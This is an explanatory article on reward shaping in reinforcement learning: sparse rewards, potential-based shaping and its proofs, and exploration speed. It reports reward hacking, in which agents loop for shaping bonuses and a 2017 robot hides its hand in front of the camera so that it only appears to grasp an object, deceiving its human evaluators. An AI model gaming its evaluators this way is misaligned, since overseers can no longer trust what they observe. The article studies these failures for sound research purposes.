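# Reward shaping for exploration in reinforcement learning and how it can distort the objective

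## What a shaping reward is and the problem it addresses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, without being shown the right actions. This works badly when the reward is almost always zero, as it is for a robot that earns a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it down in the right place. Reward shaping is a common remedy, in which the designer adds rewards during training for partial progress or for visiting unfamiliar situations. These lead the agent towards behaviour that it would seldom reach by chance. However, the agent now learns to maximise a total that includes these added rewards, and the behaviour that achieves this may do poorly at the original task.

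### States, returns and values

As an example, an agent has to open a combination lock with two buttons. At each step one button is correct, and a wrong press sends the agent back to the start. The lock opens after a fixed number of correct presses in a row, which we set to three for now.

The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the number of correct presses so far (0, 1 or 2). An *action* is a press of one button. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be as simple as tossing a coin. The *reward* is the number that follows each action, here 1 for the press that opens the lock and 0 for every other press. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. With γ = 0.9, an agent that opens the lock in three presses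 has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. One wasted press at the start lowers that to 0.9³ = 0.729.

Most learning algorithms work by estimating how much return lies ahead. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. At the start of the three-step lock, V is about 0.39 for the coin-tosser and 0.81 for the best possible policy. The Bellman equation, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as a consistency condition on values, splits each value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

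V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. For an optimal policy, one whose expected return no other policy beats from any state, the agent takes the best action at every step, and the equation becomes

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

with the maximum running over the actions a′ available in s′. The three-step lock then has these optimal values:

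| Correct presses so far | Q\* of the correct button | Q\* of the wrong button | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.729 | 1 |

The wrong button has the same value in every row because it always sends the agent back to the start, where the best return is 0.81, and the extra step discounts that return by a factor of 0.9 (0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729). An agent with this table doesn't need to plan ahead because it can pick the larger number in each row.

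Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the table, starts with a guess in every cell, often zero. After each action, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate for the next state.

### Why rare rewards defeat random play

For a longer lock with N steps, let T(k) be the average number of presses that a coin-tossing agent needs to get k correct presses in a row. After k correct presses, the agent must press once more to reach k + 1. Half the time it succeeds, and half the time it returns to the start and still needs an average of T(k + 1) presses. So T(k + 1) = T(k) + 1 + ½T(k + 1), which rearranges to T(k + 1) = 2T(k) + 2. Since T(0) = 0, the values of T(1), T(2) and T(3) are 2, 6 and 14, and in general T(N) = 2^(N+1) − 2. A lock of 10 steps takes 2,046 presses on average, one of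 20 steps takes 2,097,150, and one of 30 steps takes more than two billion.

Learning does not reduce these figures before the first success, because the agent has nothing to learn from. The task reward is *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere, and a Q-learning update on a table of zeros moves zero towards 0 + γ × 0, which changes nothing. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) makes this point about a closely related lock, where the algorithm changes none of its estimates until it happens to play the full correct sequence. The usual exploration method, taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, does not help when all the estimates are equal. The delay before the reward then slows learning further. The first success corrects only the estimate for the last press, the next success corrects the estimate for the press before it, and so on back to the start.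 Basic Q-learning with random tie-breaking needs about 4.2 million presses on average before its table holds the whole 20-step sequence.

The lock takes so many presses because the exploration is undirected, not because the lock is intrinsically hard. An agent could instead remember which button failed at each position, go straight back to the furthest position it has reached, and try something new there. At a new position that takes k correct presses to reach, this agent needs one press if it guesses right and k + 2 if it guesses wrong. Summed over all positions, this averages N(N + 5)/4 presses, or 125 for the 20-step lock. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) reports the same contrast for an imaginary diver who reaches a chest only by choosing correctly N times in a row. Undirected exploration takes 2^N dives on average, while an agent that makes the best use of what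 it has already seen takes (N + 1)/2.

Researchers have used several versions of the lock. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action ends the attempt, and a learner that does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2^H attempts for a lock of H steps. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests algorithms on a harder version with two locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, where any wrong action leads to a dead end for the rest of the attempt. An agent can find the smaller reward, settle for it, and never open the better lock, so exploration has to continue after the first success. This is part of why designers want more control over exploration than random actions give them.

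### Adding a shaping term

The idea of rewarding partial success comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only responses that came progressively closer to one. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box. Skinner called this reinforcement of successive approximations *shaping*.

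Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, applies the idea to machines. Most problems have an obvious "natural" reward, such as a win or a loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem, and shaping supplements it with rewards for progress towards a good solution. The designer keeps the task reward R, adds a shaping term F, and trains the agent on R + F. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, completes the definition by stating that the designer still judges the agent by R alone. On the 20-step lock, F might be a small reward for each correct press. The agent then needs only one lucky guess to receive some evidence that it is on the right track, where before it needed twenty in a row. The reward is now *dense*, meaning that it carries information at most steps.

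Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the pigeon for looking at the ball once it begins to touch the ball, so the bird cannot keep earning rewards just by looking. In reinforcement learning, however, a shaping term in its simplest form is a fixed formula that keeps rewarding early approximations of the target behavior for as long as training lasts.

Even a very crude addition to the reward can make learning much faster. Earlier work had concluded that, unless the designer augments the algorithm, an agent with no prior information needs at least exponential time to reach a goal for the first time, even when its actions have fully predictable effects. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the standard algorithms become tractable if the designer penalizes every action or chooses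 suitable starting values. If all estimates start at zero and every action is penalized, an action's estimate falls when the agent tries it without reaching the goal. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate then moves on to untried ones. The penalty discourages repetition without containing any information about where the goal is.

### The objective, the task reward and the shaped reward

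The same penalty can also make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose the agent loses 1 for every press. If an error returns the agent to the start of the lock, the penalties stop only when the lock opens, so opening it as quickly as possible remains the best policy. If an error ends the attempt instead, completing all 20 steps yields 1 − 20 = −19 (ignoring discounting), while a deliberate error on the first press yields −1. The best policy under R + F is then to fail immediately, which earns nothing under R alone. Any penalty below 1/19 per press would keep opening the lock optimal, but an agent that had never opened it would still learn first that failing early reduces its total penalty.

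The *intended objective* is what the designer wants. The task reward R is the designer's attempt to express that as a number, and the shaping term F is added to R to aid training. In chess, the objective might be strong play, the task reward +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the shaping term a few points for each captured piece. There are two gaps here, one between the objective and the task reward, and another between the task reward and the shaped reward R + F.

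In the penalised lock example, the task reward R was fine, and adding the shaping term F caused the problem. In a robot example that OpenAI described in 2017, the task reward itself did not match the objective. People judged whether the robot had grasped an object, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators' approval was a poor measure of the objective. Both cases are *reward hacking*, in which an agent gains reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended objective. The lock's designer can reduce or redesign F without changing R, whereas the robot's designer needs a better R.

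Shaping theory concerns the difference between learning with R and learning with R + F. Bahrpeyma organises it around two questions: when does a solution to the shaped problem still solve the original one, and when is the shaped problem easier to learn? The first question has firm answers under stated conditions. The best known is potential-based shaping, a form of F that provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Results on the second question are fewer and apply only to particular constructions. Neither kind of result helps with a bad task reward. Even with a shaping term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, OpenAI's robot would learn the same trick with its hand, possibly sooner.

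The gap between R and R + F is also much easier to measure than the gap between R and the objective. A designer can switch F off, run the trained policy and add up R. Checking whether R matches the objective requires information from outside the reward, such as a person's view of the behaviour from another angle.

### Adding, replacing, redistributing and guiding

Writers use "reward shaping" loosely for almost any change to the learning signal, but guarantees that hold for one kind of change may not hold for another. Bahrpeyma's review sorts the methods by what each does to the task reward, using its own nonstandard labels.

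When a designer *adds* a shaping reward F to the task reward R, the agent learns from R + F. Novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching rarely visited or poorly predicted states, fall into this category if they are added to a task reward. The standard theorems on shaping apply directly only to this additive case.

*Replacing* R means training on a different reward instead. A familiar example is a language model trained on scores from a second model, which learned from human comparisons of answers. Asking whether such training preserves the optimal policies of the original task makes sense only once someone has shown how the new reward relates to that task, and in many applications there is no separate task reward to compare it with.

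*Redistributing* moves the task reward to different time steps but keeps the total the same. After a successful attempt on the 20-step lock, the designer could give 0.05 for each press instead of 1 at the end. Some methods for language models similarly spread the score of a whole text over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Bahrpeyma groups redistributing with relabelling, which scores an attempt as if its outcome had been the goal. An agent that made seven correct presses and then a wrong one gets the full reward for the goal "reach seven". Relabelling does not always preserve the total reward of the original task.

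*Guiding* changes something other than the reward, such as how the agent picks its actions or the order in which it meets easy and hard versions of a task. The agent that opened the lock in 125 presses was guided by its memory of past failures, and its reward stayed at zero until the end.

The same advice can be either guidance or a shaping term. "Prefer the button you have pressed less often" is guidance if it is a rule for choosing actions, and a shaping term if the agent gets extra reward for following it. Both affect what the agent sees, but the extra reward also counts toward the return, so the agent has an incentive to pursue it for its own sake.

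## Loops caused by progress rewards, and the theorem that explained them (1994–1999)

### Robots that earned rewards for progress

A coin-tossing agent needs about two million presses to open a 20-step lock, and a physical robot has no time for that many actions. Intermediate rewards therefore appeared early in robotics. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) was one of the first papers to propose them. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996), a later summary of the robot work, described four wheeled robots that learned to collect pucks and bring them to a home area.

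The robots started with five ready-made behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting) and had to learn when to use each one. They told situations apart by four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether an intruder was near, and whether it was night. Noise and the other robots prevented quick and even exploration, even though there were only 16 possible situations.

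Mataric gave the robots separate rewards for several goals instead of a single reward for the whole task. Mataric also added *progress estimators*, functions that immediately reward or penalise a robot according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. These estimators could also trigger a switch to another behaviour. Mataric expected them to make learning less sensitive to occasional errors, encourage exploration, and reduce the chance that an unsuitable behaviour earned a reward by luck.

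The experiment measured how much of the correct policy the robots learned, averaged over twenty trials. It compared the full method with a version that had the separate rewards but no progress estimators, and with ordinary Q-learning that rewarded only delivering a puck. Mataric concluded that separate rewards and progress estimators make learning possible in complex, changing environments and speed it up in any domain.

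*Robot shaping* (Dorigo and Colombetti, 1994) borrowed the animal trainers' word "shaping" for the training of simulated and real robots. The robots learned with a classifier system, a collection of if-then rules that rewards strengthen or weaken and that a genetic algorithm recombines. Some robots had a single controller, while others had a hierarchical one that learned both basic responses and how to coordinate them. The best results came when both the controller and the training followed the structure of the target behaviour. This is closer to Skinner's staged training than to a fixed shaping formula, because the designer can fit the training strategy to the behaviour.

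### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Mataric's estimators could penalise a robot as well as reward it, but the best-known failure of the decade came from a reward that lacked the penalty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next.

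*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation of what went wrong in their first experiments. Their reward function rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but had no penalty for moving away from it. The agent then rode the bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On such a circle, the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so the agent could keep collecting rewards by repeating the lap indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

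Later accounts of the bicycle differ on the details. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says it rode in small circles to collect an infinite reward for moving near the goal, but in the original passage it circled the starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a version in which the designer adds a reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, an agent may then do better by circling safely and collecting the balancing reward. Shaping could plausibly fail this way, but the cause differs from the missing penalty that Randløv and Alstrøm described.

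The other well-known case is a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. The usual source is Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reduces the behaviour to a loop between two states, touching the ball and not touching it. The case usually appears as a short anecdote, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle case about what happens in practice, but the mechanism is the same.

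A designer can also prevent this loop by limiting how much touching the ball can earn. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) used genetic programming, which breeds programs from the best performers of each generation, to produce a team of simulated soccer players. Players got credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but each item on the scoring list outweighed all the less important items combined. The kicking score for a whole game was capped, on a scale of a hundredth of a point, while goals counted for whole points and winning for more. No amount of kicking could therefore make up for a missed goal, and once a team could score goals, the smaller items had no appreciable effect. The team finished in the middle of the field at the RoboCup-98 competition.

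### A corridor in which looping pays

A short corridor can reproduce the bicycle's problem. Its positions run from 0 to 4, with the goal at 4, and the agent can step forwards or backwards. The task gives a reward of r for the step from position 3 into the goal and −1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step and nothing for a backward one.

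At position 3, the agent can finish at once for r + 3. Alternatively, it can step back (−1), step forward again (−1 + 3 = 2), and repeat this for ever. One lap is worth −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98, and each further lap is worth 0.99² = 0.9801 times the one before. The total is

0.98 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 49.2

So the agent finishes only if r + 3 exceeds 49.2, which requires a task reward r above about 46.2 on the last step. Under the task reward alone, looping forever has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so finishing is better for any r above −100. The bonus therefore makes the wrong policy optimal for every r between −100 and about 46.2.

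The loop becomes more attractive as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.999, the reward for the last step would have to be about 496 to outweigh looping. Klassen's version of the corridor has no discounting, and every lap adds a net reward of 1, so no finite reward at the goal could outweigh looping forever.

Reducing the bonus to 2 would make a lap worth −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01, so the agent would no longer gain by looping. However, the safe size of the bonus depends on the step penalty and the discount factor, and in a realistic task also on loops that the designer has not thought of. Parr similarly says of the bicycle and the soccer robot that carefully balancing the scale of the rewards could work in principle but is tricky in practice.

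Parr also gives the intuition behind a more general remedy. If there is no discounting, the designer can make the shaping rewards around every closed loop add up to zero. In the corridor, this means a penalty of 3 for each backward step, so the agent gains nothing from the shaping term by going back and forth. The remaining problem is to find a version of this rule that works with discounting and in tasks with too many loops to check one by one.

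### The theorem

Ng and colleagues solved this problem by assigning the rewards to states first. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and builds the shaping term from the potentials at the two ends of a step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. The designer can choose any fixed numbers as potentials, including misleading ones.

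The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If F has the form above, R and R + F have the same optimal policies. The potential must stay fixed during training, and in tasks that end, the potential of the final state must be chosen carefully. In the examples here it is always zero. Bahrpeyma names the bicycle's circling as the failure that motivated this result.

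The word "potential" comes from physics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, work out the comparison in detail. The energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on its starting and ending heights, not the path between them. Likewise, the total shaping reward between two states depends only on those states and, because of discounting, on the number of steps.

### Two proofs

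The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards along a route. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as in any *telescoping sum*. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, where s_T is the last state. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so an endless route has a total shaping reward of −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does along the way.

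The agent does not control its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. The same formula applies to a route that reaches a goal with potential zero and stays there, where every shaping reward after arrival is zero.

The other proof uses the Bellman equation for the optimal values:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

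Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum, which makes no difference because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), and F for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = expected value of [ R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

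This is exactly the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With discounting and bounded rewards it has only one solution, so Q′ must be the table of optimal values under R + F:

**Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)**

In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the action with the largest value under R also has the largest value under R + F.

The telescoping sum compares whole routes from a common start, while the Bellman proof shows how shaping affects each action in each state. Ng and colleagues assume finitely many states, and their result also covers undiscounted problems if every policy is certain to reach a final state eventually. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the result to much more general state spaces, with extra conditions on the potential.

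The half of the theorem that identifies safe shaping terms also had a precursor in operations research. *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (Porteus, 1975) studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes from 2023 (not Wiewiora's entry of the same title), these included a result that Porteus called the transformation method, which is similar to the 1999 theorem. Ng and colleagues re-established it for learning agents and added a partial converse about which shaping terms are not safe.

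### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, a natural potential is 3 times the position, so positions 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The goal has potential 0. A step from position 2 to position 3 now earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, close to the old bonus of 3. The step back earns 0.99 × 6 − 9 = −3.06.

The final step has a shaping reward of 0 − 9 = −9, which seems to punish success, but an agent that loops forever loses the same 9. One lap from position 3 has a shaping total of −3.06 + 0.99 × 2.91 ≈ −0.179, and the discounted sum over endless laps is −0.179/0.0199 ≈ −9. Since both agents lose 9 to shaping, their returns differ only in the task reward.

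The table shows the returns from position 3 when the last step pays r = 20 from the task:

| Behaviour from position 3 | Task reward only | With the bonus of 3 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 20 | 23 | 11 |
| Step back once, then finish | 17.6 | 23.5 | 8.6 |
| Go back and forth for ever | −100 | 49.2 | −109 |

The bonus turns the worst of the three behaviours into the best one. The potential lowers every return by 9 and keeps the order.

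Individual steps can still have positive shaping rewards, and with discounting even a whole lap can. Suppose that the potential is instead −3 for each step that remains to the goal, so it is −3 at position 3 and −6 at position 2. A lap then has a shaping total of about +0.06, and endless laps add up to +3. The agent also earns 0 − (−3) = +3 by finishing at once, so unlike the bicycle, it gains no extra shaping reward by looping. A designer has to compare a loop with the agent's other options to judge whether it is dangerous, because a loop can have a positive reward without being better than finishing.

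### Which other shaping terms are unsafe

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve an optimal policy. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) restates their result that, if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

In the corridor, for example, looping endlessly from position 3 collects bonuses worth 3 × 0.99/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 149.2, while finishing collects a single bonus of 3. The shaping term thus favours looping by 146.2, so the agent loops instead of finishing whenever the task's own reward favours finishing by less than that. Jenner and colleagues show that if F is not potential-based, there are always two endless routes from the same state with different shaping totals. To make F fail, it is then enough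 to construct a task where the agent can choose between two such routes and the task's own reward favours the one with less shaping reward, but by less than the difference between the shaping totals.

But the designer's task may not be one where F fails. In the corridor, the bonus of 3 is harmless if the reward for the last step is 50, and a bonus of 2 is harmless for any positive final reward. In the 20-step lock, the penalty of 1 per press is harmful only if an error ends the attempt. Andre and Teller's ranking of soccer rewards similarly used knowledge of how much each kind of success could contribute to the total.

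The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so as far as the designer knows, any action could lead from any state to any other. This is unrealistic for most tasks. The designer of a grid world, for example, knows that the agent cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one, even without knowing where the walls are.

Jenner and colleagues proved the converse under a weaker assumption called *distinguishing actions*. It requires that whenever two different next states are possible from some state, the designer cannot rule out that one action leads to the first and a different action leads to the second. A grid world with unknown walls can meet this condition even though jumps are impossible, so partial knowledge of a task does not automatically make other shaping terms safe. A designer who wants to use one needs an argument based on the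 particular transitions and rewards, and has to revisit it if either changes.

### Near-optimal policies and the ideal potential

The Bellman argument also works for any fixed policy, not just optimal ones, which matters because practical learning algorithms rarely find an exactly optimal policy. If Vᵖ(s) is the value of a policy p under the task reward, its value under the shaped reward is Vᵖ(s) − Φ(s). The best achievable value falls by the same Φ(s), so the gap between the policy's value and the best achievable value stays the same. A policy within 1 point of the optimum under R + F is therefore also within 1 point under R.

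In the corridor table, stepping back once before finishing is about 2.4 points worse than finishing at once, with or without the potential. With the simple bonus, the same detour is about half a point better. The bonus can therefore mislead an agent even if it never discovers the endless loop.

The relation Q′ = Q\* − Φ also suggests a good potential. If the designer could set Φ(s) to V\*(s), the best achievable return from each state, the optimal value under shaping would be V\* − V\* = 0 everywhere. The best action in each state would then have a value of 0, and every worse action a negative value.

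For the three-step lock with γ = 0.9, this potential gives the following immediate rewards under R + F:

| Correct presses so far | Potential (V\*) | Reward for the correct button | Reward for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.271 |

Under the task reward alone, a wrong first press has no immediate consequence. With the ideal potential, every mistake brings an immediate penalty equal to the return it forfeits, so the agent can find the best policy by comparing immediate rewards. Parr notes that value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states, then converges in a single round if it starts from zero.

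A designer who knew V\* would not need a learning agent, so the practical advice is to use a rough estimate of V\* as the potential. In Parr's example, a cart must keep a pole upright and is penalized only when the pole crashes. With a potential that decreases as the pole tips away from vertical, the agent can learn that tipping is bad before it has worked out the link between tipping and crashing. A poor estimate can slow learning and waste exploration, but it does not change the optimal policy.

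### The experiments of 1999

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in simple grid worlds. In the basic version, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. At each step it tries to move in one of four directions. It succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

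From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average. An agent d squares away, counting horizontal and vertical moves, therefore needs roughly d/0.8 steps, and its optimal value is about −d/0.8. Ng and colleagues used this estimate as their potential Φ₀, so at a distance of 10 squares, for example, Φ₀ is −12.5.

Moving one square closer raises Φ₀ by 1.25, so the agent's total reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25. Moving one square away gives −2.25. Since a well-aimed attempt gains 0.8 squares on average, its average reward is −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, the same as with the ideal potential. The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with ½Φ₀, which underestimates the number of remaining steps by half. With ½Φ₀, a well-aimed attempt still averages −0.5, so the agent has to learn to account for the other half of the steps itself.

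In the harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the flags already collected as well as the position. With n of the five subgoals complete (the four flags and the goal), the potential was

Φ₀ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula assumes that the subgoals take about equally long and that the agent is on average halfway to the next one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. It doesn't change between flags, so it gives no directions to the next one. A further potential, Φ₁, used a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining cost.

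These flag rewards resemble the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball, but the agent cannot earn them repeatedly. A flag stays collected, and the state records that. If the agent could put a flag down and pick it up again, it would lose 10 points for putting it down, as many as it had earned for picking it up.

Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping terms in practice. The experiments favoured the method because the designers knew where the goal was, how often moves failed and, in the harder version, the correct order of the flags. They would know much less if the task involved a robot in an unfamiliar building. Still, the potentials needed only a rough estimate of the number of steps left, and errors in that estimate could not make a loop optimal.

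According to Parr, everybody changed how they did shaping after the paper, although practitioners sometimes omit the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping term at every step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in a state with potential 9 gets 0.09 too much per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 9 if it waits forever. If the goal has potential 0, the agent gets a shaping reward of −9 for finishing and 0 for waiting, so it may prefer to wait. With negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, the error instead penalises the agent for lingering far away. That often suits the designer, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

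## Why shaping speeds up exploration, and when it slows it (from 2003)

### A potential as a starting guess

The 1999 theorem holds for misleading potentials as well as good ones, so it does not help a designer choose one that speeds up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does during learning by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step. The second gets no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both agents experience the same sequence of states, actions and task rewards, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

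The proof is a short induction. Let D(s, a) be the total change so far in the entry for state s and action a. At the start, D is zero in both tables. Now suppose that D is still the same in both tables after some number of steps, and that action a then leads from s to s′ with a task reward of r. Q-learning changes the entry by a fixed fraction of its error, the gap between the new target and the old estimate. For the agent with shaping rewards, the error is

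r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

For the agent without them, it is

r + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, we can take it outside the maximum, and the second expression becomes the first. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and D remains the same in both tables.

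The two agents also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, and of ε-greedy, which does the same but occasionally acts at random. It is also true of softmax, which chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of their estimates. It is not true of a rule that chooses actions in proportion to the estimates themselves. With estimates of 1 and 2, an agent using that rule would take the second action twice as often as the first, but a potential of 10 would make the estimates 11 and 12 and the choice almost even.

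The equivalence extends to Sarsa and similar algorithms. For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing the table with the potential and leaving the rewards unchanged. A neural network has no table to initialize, and each update also changes its estimates for other states, so the equivalence is only a rough guide and a shaping term can still be useful.

### How a bad guess slows the search

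If the potential is too low somewhere along the right path, the agent's initial value estimates there are too low as well. Suppose the designer of the 20-step lock gives every position a potential of 5 but mistakenly sets position 7 to 2. Let γ be 0.99, let Q₀ be zero, and let each update replace the old estimate with the new value. In Wiewiora's second agent, the estimates for both buttons at position 6 start at 5. A correct press lowers its estimate to 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. A wrong press leads back to the start and lowers its estimate to 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. From then on, a greedy agent presses the wrong button whenever it reaches position 6, until the estimates at the start have fallen below 2. Each wrong press at the start lowers the estimate for that button by at most 1%, so this takes at least 92 wrong presses at the start.

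Even a constant potential affects the search, though it contains no information about which button is right. A potential of 1 at every position subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each press, so it makes exploration systematic in the same way as Koenig and Simmons's penalty. With a potential of −1, a wrong first press raises the estimated value of that press from −1 to −0.99, and a greedy agent then repeats it forever.

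Wiewiora accordingly warns that starting estimates below the true values can bring back the exponential search times that optimistic ones avoid.

Even with the ideal potential V\*, learning speed depends on the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V\* to train Q-learning agents on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, possibly many times. If they start too low, it can settle on the first action it tries, even a poor one. Agents that started at 0, the shaped value of every best action, learned quickly but took a long time to become stable. Starting slightly below 0 solved that problem.

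### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different explanation, based on how long an agent has to wait for useful feedback. Their *reward horizon* is the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback about the first of them. Formally, a task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state that the optimal policy can reach:

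- An agent that plans only for the next H steps still finds the best first action, within a chosen probability of error.
- The best H-step plan beats its rivals by enough, compared with the randomness in their returns, for the agent to identify it from a reasonable number of trials.

Laud and DeJong call the states that the optimal policy can reach the *critical region*. They proved that a simple algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy in time that is exponential in the reward horizon, less than quadratic in the size of the critical region, and independent of the total number of states. If the reward horizon is short, a robot therefore doesn't need to explore the whole building to learn one route through it.

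Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a later version of the algorithm. When the agent reaches a state where it has not yet settled on an action, it tries every H-step plan from there equally often and adopts the first action of the plan with the best average return. It then always takes that action in that state, which leads it to the next unsettled state. It stops after enough consecutive attempts without meeting an unsettled state. The learning time also grows as the least likely state in the region becomes harder to reach, so learning can still be slow with a short horizon.

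With only the final reward, the 20-step lock has a reward horizon of 20, because every plan of 19 presses from the start has a return of zero. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans of 20 presses. If the designer adds a potential that rises after every fifth correct press, the agent can search one stretch of five presses at a time, with 2⁵ = 32 plans in each of the four stretches, or 128 plans in all. If the potential rises after every correct press, the horizon is 1 and the agent has only 40 one-press plans to test.

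In general, a lock of N steps with a signal every H steps has (N/H) × 2^H plans. If H stays fixed, doubling the length of the lock doubles the number of plans, whereas without the signals it squares the number.

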